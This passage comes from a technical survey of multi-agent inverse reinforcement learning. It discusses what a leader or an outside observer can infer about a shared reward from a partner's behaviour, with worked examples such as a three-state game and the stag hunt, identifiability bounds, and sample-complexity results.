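together with the induced transitions T_μ. This is still an ordinary single-agent MDP, so the derivation of the feasibility inequalities needs only one change. Let r_b be the column of rewards r_μ(s, b) when the follower plays b in every state, and r_π the column under its observed response π. A candidate reward is feasible if and only if, for every follower action b,

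r_π − r_b + γ(P − P_b)V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r_π.

These conditions are linear in r, so the feasible set is still a cone. But the current step's reward no longer cancels, and the number of unknowns grows from 3 to 18 in the three-state game and from 392 to 9,408 in a game of Maze-Maker's size.

Making the last pair of actions part of the state would restore the state-only form, but it wouldn't help the leader. Two different follower actions could then never lead to the same next state, so Assumption B would fail and Theorem 2 would no longer guarantee that an ideal policy exists.

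### Reward that arrives a step early

Choose any number h(s) for each state and change the reward to

r′(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + h(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, b) h(s′).

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999 (the function F in the earlier definition is −h). Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions are h(s₀) − γh(s₁), γh(s₁) − γ²h(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except h(s₀). The values of each state s and of every follower action in s therefore rise by h(s) under every joint policy, so comparisons between actions and best responses to every leader policy stay the same.

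In the three-state game, take r* = (0, 1, 3) and h = (0, 0, −3). The state rewards become (0, 1, 0), but taking the route to state 3 now earns 2.7, and jumping earns 0.9 because it reaches state 3 one time in three. The pair therefore receives state 3's reward of 3 one step earlier, discounted to 2.7. If the leader always sends the route to state 3 and the follower takes it, the three states have values 27, 28 and 27, compared with 27, 28 and 30 under r*.

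A leader who adopts r′ in this game loses no value under r*. From any given starting state, r′ adds the same amount to the value of every joint policy, so the best joint policy under r′ is also the best under r*.

Planning with r′ can go wrong when the transitions change. Suppose the leader's first and third actions swap their effects, so that action 3 now sends the route to state 1. The reward r′ still gives 2.7 for taking the route while the leader plays action 3, so a leader who plans with r′ expects 27 from playing action 3 everywhere. The follower, whose reward is r*, takes the route because it leads to state 1. From state 1 the pair gets 12, although it could get 27 if the leader played action 1.

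The leader cannot detect this error beforehand by trying more policies in the original game, because the adjustment to r(s, a, b) uses the transitions of that same pair of actions. When the leader changes μ, the averaged reward and the averaged transitions change together, and each state's value still differs by exactly h(s). *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) proves the corresponding result in economics, where a researcher tries to infer a firm's profits from its choices. The firm corresponds to the follower and its rivals to the leader. If the firm's payoff may depend in any way on the state and on everyone's actions, any collection of rival policies under one transition law leaves at least N dimensions of the payoff undetermined, where N is the number of states. One of these dimensions is the added constant.

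A change in the transition law T can expose the shaping. Suppose the jump no longer reaches state 3 but leads to states 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, while the leader sends the route to state 2. Under r*, the follower takes the route. Under r′, the follower would jump, because the jump still brings an extra reward of 0.9, which exceeds the 0.45 that the follower loses by jumping once. Observing the follower take the route therefore rules out r′.

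This obstacle exists only if the reward may depend on the leader's action. If the reward depends only on the state and the follower's action, the adjustment would have to use T_μ, and an adjustment that fits one leader policy generally doesn't fit another. This is why two leader policies could identify such a reward in the previous section.

### What the leader's own action is worth

Suppose the agents play a single round, with no states. The leader picks a row and the follower picks left or right. Here are two possible shared rewards, R and R′:

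| Leader's action | R: left | R: right | R′: left | R′: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

If the leader plays row 1 with probability p, the follower gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 by playing left instead of right, under either reward. A best-responding follower plays left when p is above 1/2 and right when it is below. A softmax follower also behaves identically under R and R′, because its probabilities depend only on this difference.

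Committing to either row earns the leader 1 under R, but under R′ row 1 earns 1 and row 2 earns 6. If the true reward is R′, a leader that believes R may settle on row 1 and lose 5 in every round, and the follower's responses will never contradict its belief. In general, a different constant can be added to each row without changing the follower's behaviour. That behaviour shows how much the follower's own choice matters given what the leader does, but not how much the leader's choice is worth in itself.

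Tewolde and Conitzer, in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, study which changes to the payoffs of a one-shot game leave best responses intact. They consider *separable* transformations, which replace each payoff with a function of that payoff alone. The function may differ between players and outcomes. They prove that a separable transformation preserves every player's best responses in every game if and only if it multiplies each player's payoffs by a positive number and adds a term that depends only on the other players' actions. Exactly the same transformations preserve the set of Nash equilibria in every game.

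Tewolde and Conitzer call these transformations positive affine. In their sense, the follower's payoffs in R′ are a positive affine transformation of those in R, with a scale of 1 and 5 added in row 2. They are not one in the stricter sense used for Aff(r*), because the constant differs between rows. The difference matters when the players share a reward. The theorem transforms each player's payoffs separately, so the term added to the follower's payoffs need not be added to the leader's. With a shared reward, the term is added to both players' payoffs, and it changes the leader's choices but not the follower's.

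The theorem also concerns transformations that work in every game. Two particular games can have the same best responses without being related in this way, and Tewolde and Conitzer reproduce an example by Liu from 1996. Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, give another, which has worse consequences for a leader. Written as a shared reward, with x and y any positive numbers, it is:

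| Leader's action | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 | Follower plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | −2y |
| 2 | −x | 0 | −y |
| 3 | −2x | 0 | y |

The follower's action 2 always gives it a payoff of 0. If the leader plays its actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the follower's action 1 is better than action 2 when p₁ > p₂ + 2p₃, and action 3 is better than action 2 when p₃ > p₂ + 2p₁. These conditions cannot both hold, and neither depends on x or y, so the follower's best responses are the same for all positive x and y. The leader gets x by committing to action 1 and y by committing to action 3, but observing the follower's best responses, however many, cannot show which is larger.

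Morris and Ui explain such cases with a general rule that holds for almost all games. Two games have the same best responses if and only if the same pairs of actions can tie for best and, for each such pair, the payoff differences in one game are a positive multiple of those in the other. The multiple may vary from pair to pair. In the example, actions 1 and 3 never tie for best, so the scales of x and y can vary independently.

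A softmax follower's mistakes reveal the ratio of x to y, but not a constant added to a whole row.

### Averages over the leader's actions

In a game with several states, the follower's choices affect the next state, which in turn affects how much the leader's future actions add to or subtract from the reward. The follower may therefore respond to a reward term that depends only on the leader's action.

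Suppose that in the three-state game, the leader's action 3, which sends the route to state 3, reduces the pair's reward by 4 each time, regardless of the state or the follower's action. Each of the four policies in the opening example uses the same rule in every state, so the average reduction under that policy is also the same in every state, and the follower responds exactly as it would without the reduction. The four responses therefore cannot reveal that always sending the route to state 3 is now worth −13 from state 1 instead of 27, or that the leader would do better to play action 1, which is worth 12.

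A leader policy that treats the states differently can change the follower's behaviour. If the leader plays action 3 in state 3 and action 1 elsewhere, staying in state 3 yields 3 − 4 = −1 per step, so the follower jumps away from a state where it would otherwise have stayed.

More generally, suppose we add a term g(s, a) to the reward. This term affects the follower only through its average in each state, Σ_a μ(a | s) g(s, a), so it does not change the follower's behaviour if this average is the same in all states. The average may differ between episodes, because adding a constant throughout an episode does not affect behaviour.

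Counting shows how many leader policies it takes to exclude such terms. With N states and |A| leader actions, g has N|A| values. For each policy, requiring the N averages to be equal imposes N − 1 equations. After E policies, at least N|A| − (N − 1)E dimensions of hidden terms therefore remain. A constant g always stays hidden, so the leader needs to bring this number down to 1, which takes at least

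⌈(N|A| − 1)/(N − 1)⌉

policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. With three states and three leader actions, the hidden terms have 9 dimensions before the leader has played anything, then 7, 5, 3 and 1, so it needs four policies. Whenever there are at least as many states as leader actions, the formula gives one more than the number of leader actions, or seven for a game of Maze-Maker's size. In a one-shot game there is only one state, N − 1 is zero, and no number of policies is enough.

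Liu and Lin derive this bound for a player whose payoff may depend on everything, and prove that it is sharp. With that many policies and two transition laws, some design identifies the payoff up to an added constant. The design observes the player's response to each policy under both laws, giving eight responses for three states and three leader actions. The result assumes that the player is noisy and that the observer knows its discount factor and the distribution of its random shocks. If the shocks have the standard logit form, this player behaves like the entropy-regularised follower of the previous section.

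Additional transition laws cannot replace missing policies, because a hidden term has the same average in every state, wherever the transitions lead. Additional policies cannot replace the second law either, because of potential shaping. Liu and Lin numerically check the smallest case, which has two states, two actions for each player and eight unknown payoffs. Three policies under one law determine six independent combinations of the payoffs. Adding the second law raises this to seven, leaving only the constant undetermined.

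| The reward may depend on | Leader policies needed | Transition laws needed |
|---|---|---|
| The state | 1 | 1 |
| The state and the follower's action | 2 | 1 |
| The state and both agents' actions | 4 | 2 |

The table is for three states, two follower actions and three leader actions, with a noisy follower whose noise the leader knows. It gives the smallest numbers that can identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the leader chooses suitable policies. (The first row relies on the rank condition from the previous section.)

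Partial prior knowledge of how the reward depends on the leader's actions reduces the requirement. Suppose the leader's three actions are levels of effort, and the leader knows that the reward changes linearly with effort, at a rate that may depend on the state and the follower's action. Liu and Lin's formula then uses 2 instead of 3 for the number of leader actions, because a line has two parameters. Three policies are enough with two transition laws. For almost every transition law, that law alone is also enough if the leader plays more policies. At least four are necessary, and an explicit construction uses five.

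The savings are larger when the follower has several partners. With five partners who have two actions each, an unrestricted reward requires 33 policies in a game with at least 32 states. If the partners' effects are additive, seven policies are enough.

### Policies that differ too little

The count above concerns exact probabilities. Policies that play an action with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 are different enough to satisfy it, but the follower's responses to them will hardly differ. If action 3 lowers the reward by 4, raising its probability in one state by 0.1 lowers the average reward there by 0.4, and raising it by 0.01 lowers the average by only 0.04. The number of observations needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the smaller change needs about 100 times as many.

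Liu and Lin prove that no choice of transition laws avoids this. Let η be the largest distance of any observed partner policy from a common baseline, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. The part of the payoff that is hardest to measure affects the data by at most a constant times η. If the payoff depends jointly on the actions of two partners who randomise independently, the effect is proportional to η², because both partners have to change their policies together. Making η ten times smaller then requires 10,000 times as much data for the same precision.

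In their simulations with one rival and 2,000 markets, reducing η from 0.4 to 0.02 widened the confidence interval for a payoff comparison that involves the rival from 0.30 to 8.8. The interval for a comparison that doesn't involve the rival stayed close to 0.11.

The same problem appears in data on American and Southwest Airlines. The two carriers appear together in 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of those route-quarters, so its behaviour varied little. With Liu and Lin's main division of the data into states, 42 of 48 payoff dimensions are identified. But even the best-measured comparison that involves the rival has an interval 52.7 logit units wide, while observed behaviour spans only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information. Liu and Lin present these figures as a diagnosis of what the data can show,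 and do not estimate how much Southwest affects American's profits. A leader who chooses its own policies has an advantage over Liu and Lin because it can make those policies as different as it likes.

### Several partners instead of several policies

All of this assumes that the leader and follower have the same reward. A follower who cares more about its own effort than about the leader's would respond differently, and the leader might mistake this selfishness for a different shared reward.

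*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives each agent i an *intrinsic reward* rᵢ(s, aᵢ), which depends on the state and the agent's own action. An agent maximises its intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. Its altruism, λ, is 0 if it is selfish and negative if it wants to harm others. If both agents in a pair have λ = 1, each maximises the sum of the two intrinsic rewards, which is then a shared reward. The model assumes that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, that each has the same λ towards all the others, and that they play a noisy equilibrium in which each gives an entropy-regularised response to the others.

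Even an observer who knows every λ can identify the intrinsic rewards from one group only up to potential shaping under the transitions that the partners' policies induce. A new partner has a different policy, which induces different transitions. Because an intrinsic reward does not depend on the partner's action, a shaping adjustment that fits one group need not fit the other. The second group therefore serves the same purpose as the leader's second policy when the reward depends only on the state and the follower's action, and the same rank condition applies as for two environments.

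Changing an agent's partner also reveals its altruism, which changing one partner's policy may not do. An altruistic agent takes on some of its partner's preferences, in proportion to λ, and these differ from partner to partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis's theorem states that if each agent appears in two groups that meet the rank condition, the observer can identify every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. For pairs, three agents are enough, since they form three pairs and each agent appears in two. The theorem also needs each agent to have at least one partner whose intrinsic reward is not constant, because otherwise the agent's λ adds only a constant to its reward and cannot be identified.

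They tested this in a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs work each shift. The chefs were selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The method used 1,000 trajectories, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, using data from all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in the intrinsic rewards from 0.225 to 0.016 and the error in λ from 0.076 to 0.008.

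Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that planned with the inferred rewards and a chosen level of altruism. When the rewards were inferred from all three pairs, the other chef did almost as well at every level of altruism as with a partner that planned with the true rewards. When a competing method inferred the rewards from only one pair, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the other chef and sometimes left the chef worse off.

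How much it helps to use several groups depends on the inference method. In random games with three players and 512 states, using four groups instead of one reduced the error in λ from 0.352 to 0.024 for one method, but only from 0.059 to 0.040 for another. In all these experiments the simulated agents played the noisy equilibrium that the theory assumes, so the results do not show how well the methods would work with people.

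## What can be learned from watching a cooperating pair without intervening?

Suppose both agents know the shared reward and have settled on a joint policy. An outsider who does not know the reward sees what each agent does in every state but cannot change either policy. Like the leader in the game of Kleine Büning and colleagues, the outsider knows the transitions and asks which rewards could explain the behaviour. The answer depends on how good the outsider assumes the joint policy is.

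### Joint optimality and equilibrium

A pair is *jointly optimal* if no other joint policy earns more reward. It then behaves like a single agent whose actions are pairs of actions, so the single-agent feasibility inequalities apply to it. If the agents have m and n actions and play one pair in a given state, each of the other mn − 1 pairs contributes one inequality.

A *Nash equilibrium* requires only that neither agent can gain by changing its own policy while the other's stays the same, so a state contributes just (m − 1) + (n − 1) inequalities.

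When the two agents have 6 and 4 actions, as in Maze-Maker, joint optimality gives 23 inequalities per state and equilibrium gives 8. The other 15 compare the observed pair of actions with pairs in which both agents' actions are changed. Over 392 states, the totals are 9,016 and 3,136.

Every jointly optimal policy is an equilibrium, because changing one agent's policy is one way to change the joint policy. But some equilibria are not jointly optimal. An observer who assumes only that the pair is in equilibrium is therefore less likely to be wrong, but can rule out fewer rewards.

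In the three-state game, the best joint policy under r* = (0, 1, 3) is for the leader to send the route to state 3 and the follower to take it. Joint optimality implies r₃ ≥ r₁ and r₃ ≥ r₂. Equilibrium implies the same here, because the leader could have sent the route to state 1 or state 2 without the follower changing its policy. The follower's response to an uninformed leader showed only that 2r₃ ≥ r₁ + r₂. The outsider learns more here because the leader's choice is also evidence, but it still cannot tell (0, 1, 3) from (2, 0, 3).

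Now suppose that the leader sends the route to state 1 and the follower jumps everywhere. This is also an equilibrium under r*, because the leader's action has no effect while the follower jumps, and the follower would earn less by taking a route to the worst state. The pair earns 12 from state 1 instead of 27.

An outsider who assumes the pair is in equilibrium infers r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁, which is true of r*. If they instead assume joint optimality, they wrongly conclude that the reward is constant, because the pair could have gone to any state but chose one at random.

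An outsider could also identify Aff(r*) by watching a pair play Kleine Büning and colleagues' ideal policy, but a pair that knows r* has no reason to play a policy with such low reward.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review earlier work on several agents. Natarajan and colleagues (2010) assumed a central controller, which is the closest of these settings to joint optimality. In 2014, Lin and colleagues studied zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In 2018 they extended the method to games with arbitrary payoffs and several definitions of equilibrium.

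Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce a problem with N agents to N single-agent problems, so the method scales well. But if each problem holds the other agents' policies fixed, it covers only what one agent could gain by changing its own actions, and two agents with 6 and 4 actions again yield 8 inequalities per state instead of 23.

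### The stag hunt

The difference between the two assumptions is easiest to see in a game with no states. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. In Freihaut and Ramponi's version, a hunter gets A if both hunt stag, D if both hunt hare, B for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and C for hunting stag while the other hunts hare. If B = C, the two hunters always get the same amount, so they share a reward. With A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0, the shared reward is:

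| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 0 | 1 |

Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria, because a hunter who switches alone gets 0. Only (Stag, Stag) is jointly optimal.

Write r_SH for the reward when hunter 1 hunts stag and hunter 2 hunts hare, and so on for the other outcomes. Here is what an outsider can infer from each equilibrium:

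| Observed play | Assuming equilibrium | Assuming joint optimality |
|---|---|---|
| (Stag, Stag) | r_SS is at least r_SH and r_HS | r_SS is the largest of the four |
| (Hare, Hare) | r_HH is at least r_SH and r_HS | r_HH is the largest of the four |

If the outsider sees (Stag, Stag) and assumes it is an equilibrium, r_HH can be any number, because both hunters would have to change their choice to reach (Hare, Hare). Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which r_HH is −1. Hunting stag is then better whatever the other hunter does, so (Hare, Hare) is no longer an equilibrium. If r_HH were 1,000, a learner using this reward would have both hunters hunt hare, earning a true reward of 1 instead of 3. Assuming joint optimality rules out such a value because it requires r_SS ≥ r_HH.

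When the pair has settled on (Hare, Hare), however, the outsider who assumes joint optimality wrongly concludes that hare is the better joint choice. Assuming equilibrium instead keeps the true reward in the feasible set.

In another of Freihaut and Ramponi's examples, a hunter who hunts hare alone gets 2, one who hunts stag alone gets −1, and both get −10 if they both hunt hare. (Stag, Stag) is still an equilibrium, but so are the two outcomes in which the hunters choose different animals. An outsider could therefore mistake a game that rewards matching choices for one that rewards different choices.

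The same February 2025 version of the paper gives a general formula for the feasible rewards that contradicts these examples. As printed, the formula makes r_HH equal to r_SS after the outsider has seen (Stag, Stag). The examples are right, because an equilibrium does not restrict an agent's reward for outcomes that would require its partner to play differently.

### How much a wrong reward can cost

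Freihaut and Ramponi measure a learner's error by the *Nash gap*, the most any agent could gain under the true reward by changing its own policy. In their published version, they prove that observing one equilibrium can leave a gap of order 1/(1 − γ), even if the learner picks a non-constant reward from the exact feasible set. In their example game, the agents' first actions determine which of three states they stay in forever.

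A shared-reward version of this game shows how the gap arises. If both agents play action 1, they go to a state worth 2 per step. If both play action 2, they go to a state worth 0, and if their actions differ, they go to a state worth 1. An outsider who sees both play action 1 and assumes equilibrium learns only that the first state is at least as good as the one they reach when their actions differ.

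A learner may then believe that the state reached by playing action 2 together is the best. If a new pair acts on this belief, it earns nothing, and either agent could get 1 per step by switching actions while the other does not. The Nash gap is therefore γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

The Nash gap is a poor measure for agents who share a reward. When γ = 0.9, the pair in this example loses 18, which is twice the gap. In the stag hunt, (Hare, Hare) has a gap of zero but earns 1 instead of 3.

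To remove the ambiguity, Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter definition. A reward counts as feasible only if every equilibrium of the true game is also an equilibrium under that reward. In the stag hunt with a shared reward, this leaves exactly Aff(r*). The game has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter hunts stag with probability 1/4 and both choices are worth 3/4. For the hunters to be indifferent at these probabilities, a shared reward must satisfy

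r_SH = r_HS and r_SS − r_SH = 3(r_HH − r_SH).

Since (Stag, Stag) is also an equilibrium, r_SS ≥ r_SH, which excludes negative multiples of r*.

But a pair that plays this third equilibrium earns 0.75 on average, less than at either of the others, so an outsider is unlikely to see a competent pair play it. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. A shared reward makes one equilibrium easier to find, because the best joint policy is an equilibrium and solves a single-agent problem, but the stricter definition requires finding every equilibrium.

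### A noisy pair

Freihaut and Ramponi also propose assuming that both agents are entropy-regularised. The pair is then in a *quantal response equilibrium*, the noisy equilibrium that Villin and Dimitrakakis assume. Every action has a positive probability, so each hunter's choice also depends on the rewards when the other hunts hare.

In the February version, they work through a case in which hunter 1 hunts stag with probability 0.78 and hunter 2 with probability 0.89. The log-ratio equations for a softmax follower also hold for each hunter here. With inverse temperatures of 0.5 and 1, they give

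0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = 2.53
0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = 2.09

Doubling the top equation and subtracting the bottom one gives A − B ≈ 2.97, so D − C ≈ 1.03. The true differences are 3 and 1, and the errors come from rounding the probabilities to two digits.

The paper describes 0.5 and 1 as the weights on the entropy bonus, but its probabilities fit only if these numbers are inverse temperatures. With a weight of 0.5, hunter 1 would hunt stag more than 99% of the time. The paper also prints B − A = 3, but its equations give −3.

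Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that the four payoffs are not identifiable, because the outsider knows only two differences between them. But if the outsider also knows that the hunters share a reward, then B = C, and the two differences determine that reward up to a constant.

The example relies on the hunters having different inverse temperatures. If these were equal and the hunters hunted stag equally often, the two equations would be identical, and the outsider could not work out A − B and D − C separately.

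It also relies on the reward being the same whichever hunter hunts stag alone. A general shared reward has four unknowns, r_SS, r_SH, r_HS and r_HH, and the hunters' probabilities give only two equations. This leaves two dimensions undetermined, one of which is the added constant. The other can change which outcome is best. For example, this shared reward explains the same behaviour almost exactly:

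| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 0 | −4 |
| Hunter 1: hare | −3.5 | 1 |

Under this reward, hunter 1 gains 2.565 by hunting stag against a partner who hunts stag 89% of the time, compared with 2.56 under the true reward. Hunter 2 gains 2.13, compared with 2.12. The pair would do best under this reward if both hunted hare, but they rarely do, because a hunter who switches to hare will probably be the only one to switch.

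If the two agents have m and n actions, their shared reward has mn unknowns in each state, and observing a noisy pair gives (m − 1) + (n − 1) equations. For 6 and 4 actions in a game without states, that is 24 unknowns and 8 equations, so at least 16 dimensions of the reward remain undetermined, including the additive constant.

The outsider can learn more if the reward depends only on the state, because the follower's mistakes alone can then reveal the reward up to a constant, as in the game with an uninformed leader. The leader's mistakes can only add information.

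Freihaut and Ramponi also favour the noisy model because, they write, it has a single equilibrium, but the work they cite concerns competitive games. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium is unique only if the hunters are noisy enough. If both have an inverse temperature of 4, there are three equilibria, in which each hunts stag with probability 0.03, 0.13 or almost 1. The log-ratio equations hold at all three, so the outsider can still use them, but even with the correct reward, the outsider cannot predict which equilibrium another pair will reach.

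In experiments on simple games, rewards inferred from noisy equilibria led to no new pure-strategy equilibria. They also correlated more closely with the true rewards than rewards inferred from exact equilibria did.

### Rewards with fewer unknowns

The outsider can make up for the missing equations if it knows something about the form of the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that if the reward is the sum of a term for one agent's action and a term for the other's, two sufficiently different environments identify it up to a constant.

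In a game without states, watching a single noisy pair is enough to identify the shared reward, up to a constant, if that reward is the sum of one term for each agent's action. If the agents have m and n actions, such a reward has m + n − 1 free values, and the pair's behaviour gives m + n − 2 equations, so only the constant is undetermined. But the agents in such a game don't need to coordinate, because the best action for each is the same whatever the other does. The stag hunt does not have a reward of this form. Its payoffs for matching actions add up to 3 + 1 and its payoffs for mismatched actions add up to 0 + 0, and the two sums would have to be equal.

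*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* assumes instead that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. The weights are identifiable if and only if the m + n − 2 equations have rank d, so at most eight weights can be identified when the players have 6 and 4 actions. The result is for zero-sum games, but it also holds for a shared reward, because the equations differ only in the sign of one player's log-ratios.

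*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also studies competitive games and estimates the players' rationality parameter together with the rewards. For a cooperating pair, this could work only if some convention fixed the scale of the reward, because softmax behaviour does not determine that scale when the inverse temperatures are unknown.

A change of partner can also provide equations, again in place of a change of environment. Freihaut and Ramponi's theorem on this case requires the agent's average reward for each action to be the same with both partners, which is true when the reward doesn't depend on the partner's action. An outsider who watches one fixed pair never sees a change of partner.

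### How many observations does the outsider need?

So far the outsider has known each agent's exact probabilities. If it has to estimate them from observed actions, even the feasible set can be impossible to learn. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* for two players with n actions each in a game without states.

Their stag hunt argument assumes that hunter 2 always hunts stag. If hunter 1 also always hunts stag, then stag must be at least as good for hunter 1 as hare. If hunter 1 hunts hare once in a million times, the two choices must be equally good for hunter 1. The feasible sets in these two cases are far apart, but the outsider would need millions of observations to tell which case it is in. Because hunter 1 could hunt hare arbitrarily rarely, no fixed number of observations is always enough.

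The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has at least some minimum probability p. To estimate the set of feasible payoffs to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the outsider then needs a number of observations proportional to

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The term on the left is the number of observations it takes for a rare action to appear. For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it is about 300. The term on the right is the cost of estimating the frequencies precisely enough.

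If the players are only close to equilibrium, each losing at most α, the outsider no longer needs a minimum probability. The number of observations is then proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

when ε is small, so players ten times closer to equilibrium require ten times as many observations. In both cases, Barbara and colleagues' method simply treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and returns every payoff that would explain them. They prove that no other method has a better worst-case rate.

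These results cover zero-sum games and games with arbitrary payoffs. They don't treat cooperation separately. Games with a shared reward are a special case of games with arbitrary payoffs, but an outsider who knows that the reward is shared would want to use this fact. Barbara and colleagues found no simple way to turn an estimate for arbitrary payoffs into one for zero-sum games. Keeping only exactly zero-sum payoffs may leave too few, while allowing approximately zero-sum ones may leave too many. The same difficulty presumably arises with shared rewards.

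For noisy pairs in games with states, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that a number of samples of order

γ²R²|S|mn / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²Δ⁴)

is sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. Here |S| is the number of states, R is the largest possible reward and Δ is the probability of the rarest action. In their stag hunt, Δ is 0.11, so the factor 1/Δ⁴ is about 6,800. If the rarest action had a probability of 1%, the factor would be 100 million. The bound may be far from tight, and it assumes that the learner can request a sample for any state and any pair of actions, which an outsider cannot do.

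An outsider may also see too little of how the pair acts in some states. The analysis in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* requires the pair to visit every state with at least some minimum frequency, and the number of observations needed grows as this frequency falls. In the three-state game, a pair that knows r* stays in state 3, so an outsider would rarely, if ever, see what it does in the other two.

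Observed pairs may also fail to play any exact equilibrium. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) handles this by scoring each candidate reward instead of accepting or rejecting it. For every observation, the score adds up what each player could have gained by best-responding to the others' observed actions. According to the paper, the most common method enforces equilibrium conditions exactly and is very sensitive to noisy data.

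Suppose the hunters choose (Stag, Stag) 98 times, and hunter 1 hunts hare alone twice. Under the true reward, hunter 1 could have gained 3 each of those two times by switching to stag, and hunter 2 could have gained 1 by switching to hare, so the average score is 0.08. A reward with r_HH = 0 scores 0.06, and a constant reward scores 0. Choosing the reward with the lowest score would therefore favour the wrong reward even if the outsider excluded constant ones.

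If the outsider instead compares each observation with the best joint action, both (3, 0, 0, 1) and the version with r_HH = 0 score 0.06, and the score rises once r_HH exceeds 3. This comparison assumes the hunters were aiming for the best joint outcome, so it would mislead the outsider if they had settled on (Hare, Hare).

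## Does the leader need to identify the reward to cooperate well?

A leader can learn at most Aff(r*) from a best-responding follower, but it may need to know much less to cooperate well. In the three-state game, the pair does best under r* = (0, 1, 3) if the leader sends the route to state 3 and the follower takes it. The leader makes the same plan under any reward in which state 3 is strictly the best. On the loop of scaled rewards, where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, these rewards fill two of the six edges, while r* scales to a single point.

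The reward (2, 0, 3) lies on one of those edges. It ranks states 1 and 2 in the wrong order, but this doesn't reduce what the pair earns unless the game changes. Suppose state 3 becomes unreachable, and the jump leads to state 1 or state 2 with probability 1/2 each. A leader with the reward (2, 0, 3) sends the route to state 1, the follower keeps jumping, and from state 1 the pair earns 4.5 instead of 9. A leader who only wants to play the current game well can therefore tolerate errors that would hurt it in a changed game or mislead it about what the follower wants.

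### Rewards that are good enough

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the follower responds optimally, the leader can do no better than commit to its part of an optimal joint policy. This is why Algorithm 1 can plan as if the leader controlled both agents. The leader therefore does as well planning with another reward as with r* if every joint policy that is optimal under that reward is also optimal under r*.

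A leader with a nearly correct reward will choose a nearly optimal plan. If the leader's reward differs from r* by at most ε in every state, the value of any joint policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). The leader's plan then falls short of the best one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.9. Multiplying the leader's reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves its plan unchanged, so ε can be measured after the positive affine transformation that brings the leader's reward closest to r*.

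Averaging good rewards is usually safe too, which matters for a leader who plans with the average of many sampled rewards. Kleine Büning and colleagues state that the rewards whose optimal joint policies are all optimal under r* form a convex set, so that the average of two such rewards is also in the set. Their proof assumes that all these rewards have the same optimal joint policies as r*, which can fail when r* has ties. For example, if the true reward in the three-state game were (0, 1, 1), then (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) would each lead the pair to a best state, but their average, (3, 2, 2), would lead it to state 1, the worst.

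### When the follower makes mistakes

With a noisy follower, the leader's half of an optimal joint policy may no longer be its best commitment. Kleine Büning and colleagues show this with a small, undiscounted game. The follower alone first chooses between a room with a reward of x and a corridor. In the corridor, the leader alone decides whether the pair reaches a smaller reward, y, or nothing. The game then ends.

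Let x = 2 and y = 1. An optimal follower always enters the room, so the leader loses nothing by leaving the smaller reward open. A softmax follower with β = 1 enters the room with probability 0.73 if the smaller reward is open, and the pair earns 1.73 on average. If the leader closes it off, the corridor is worth nothing, so the follower enters the room with probability 0.88 and the pair earns 1.76 on average. Closing off the smaller reward makes a mistake worse for the pair, so the follower makes it less often, which more than makes up for the reward of 1 that the pair no longer collects after a mistake.

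This holds only if the pair starts at the beginning. A pair that starts in the corridor gets 1 if the leader has left the smaller reward open and 0 otherwise. The leader must commit before the episode begins, so its best policy depends on how often each starting state occurs. Here it should close off the smaller reward only if more than about 97% of episodes start at the beginning.

A commitment is *dominating* if it does at least as well as every other commitment from every starting state. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a dominating commitment may not exist if the follower plays each action with probability proportional to any strictly increasing function of its value. This makes planning harder, because the standard method, dynamic programming, finds the best action state by state and relies on one policy being best from every state.

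The best commitment also depends on how noisy the follower is:

| Inverse temperature β | Average reward if the smaller reward is open | Average reward if it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

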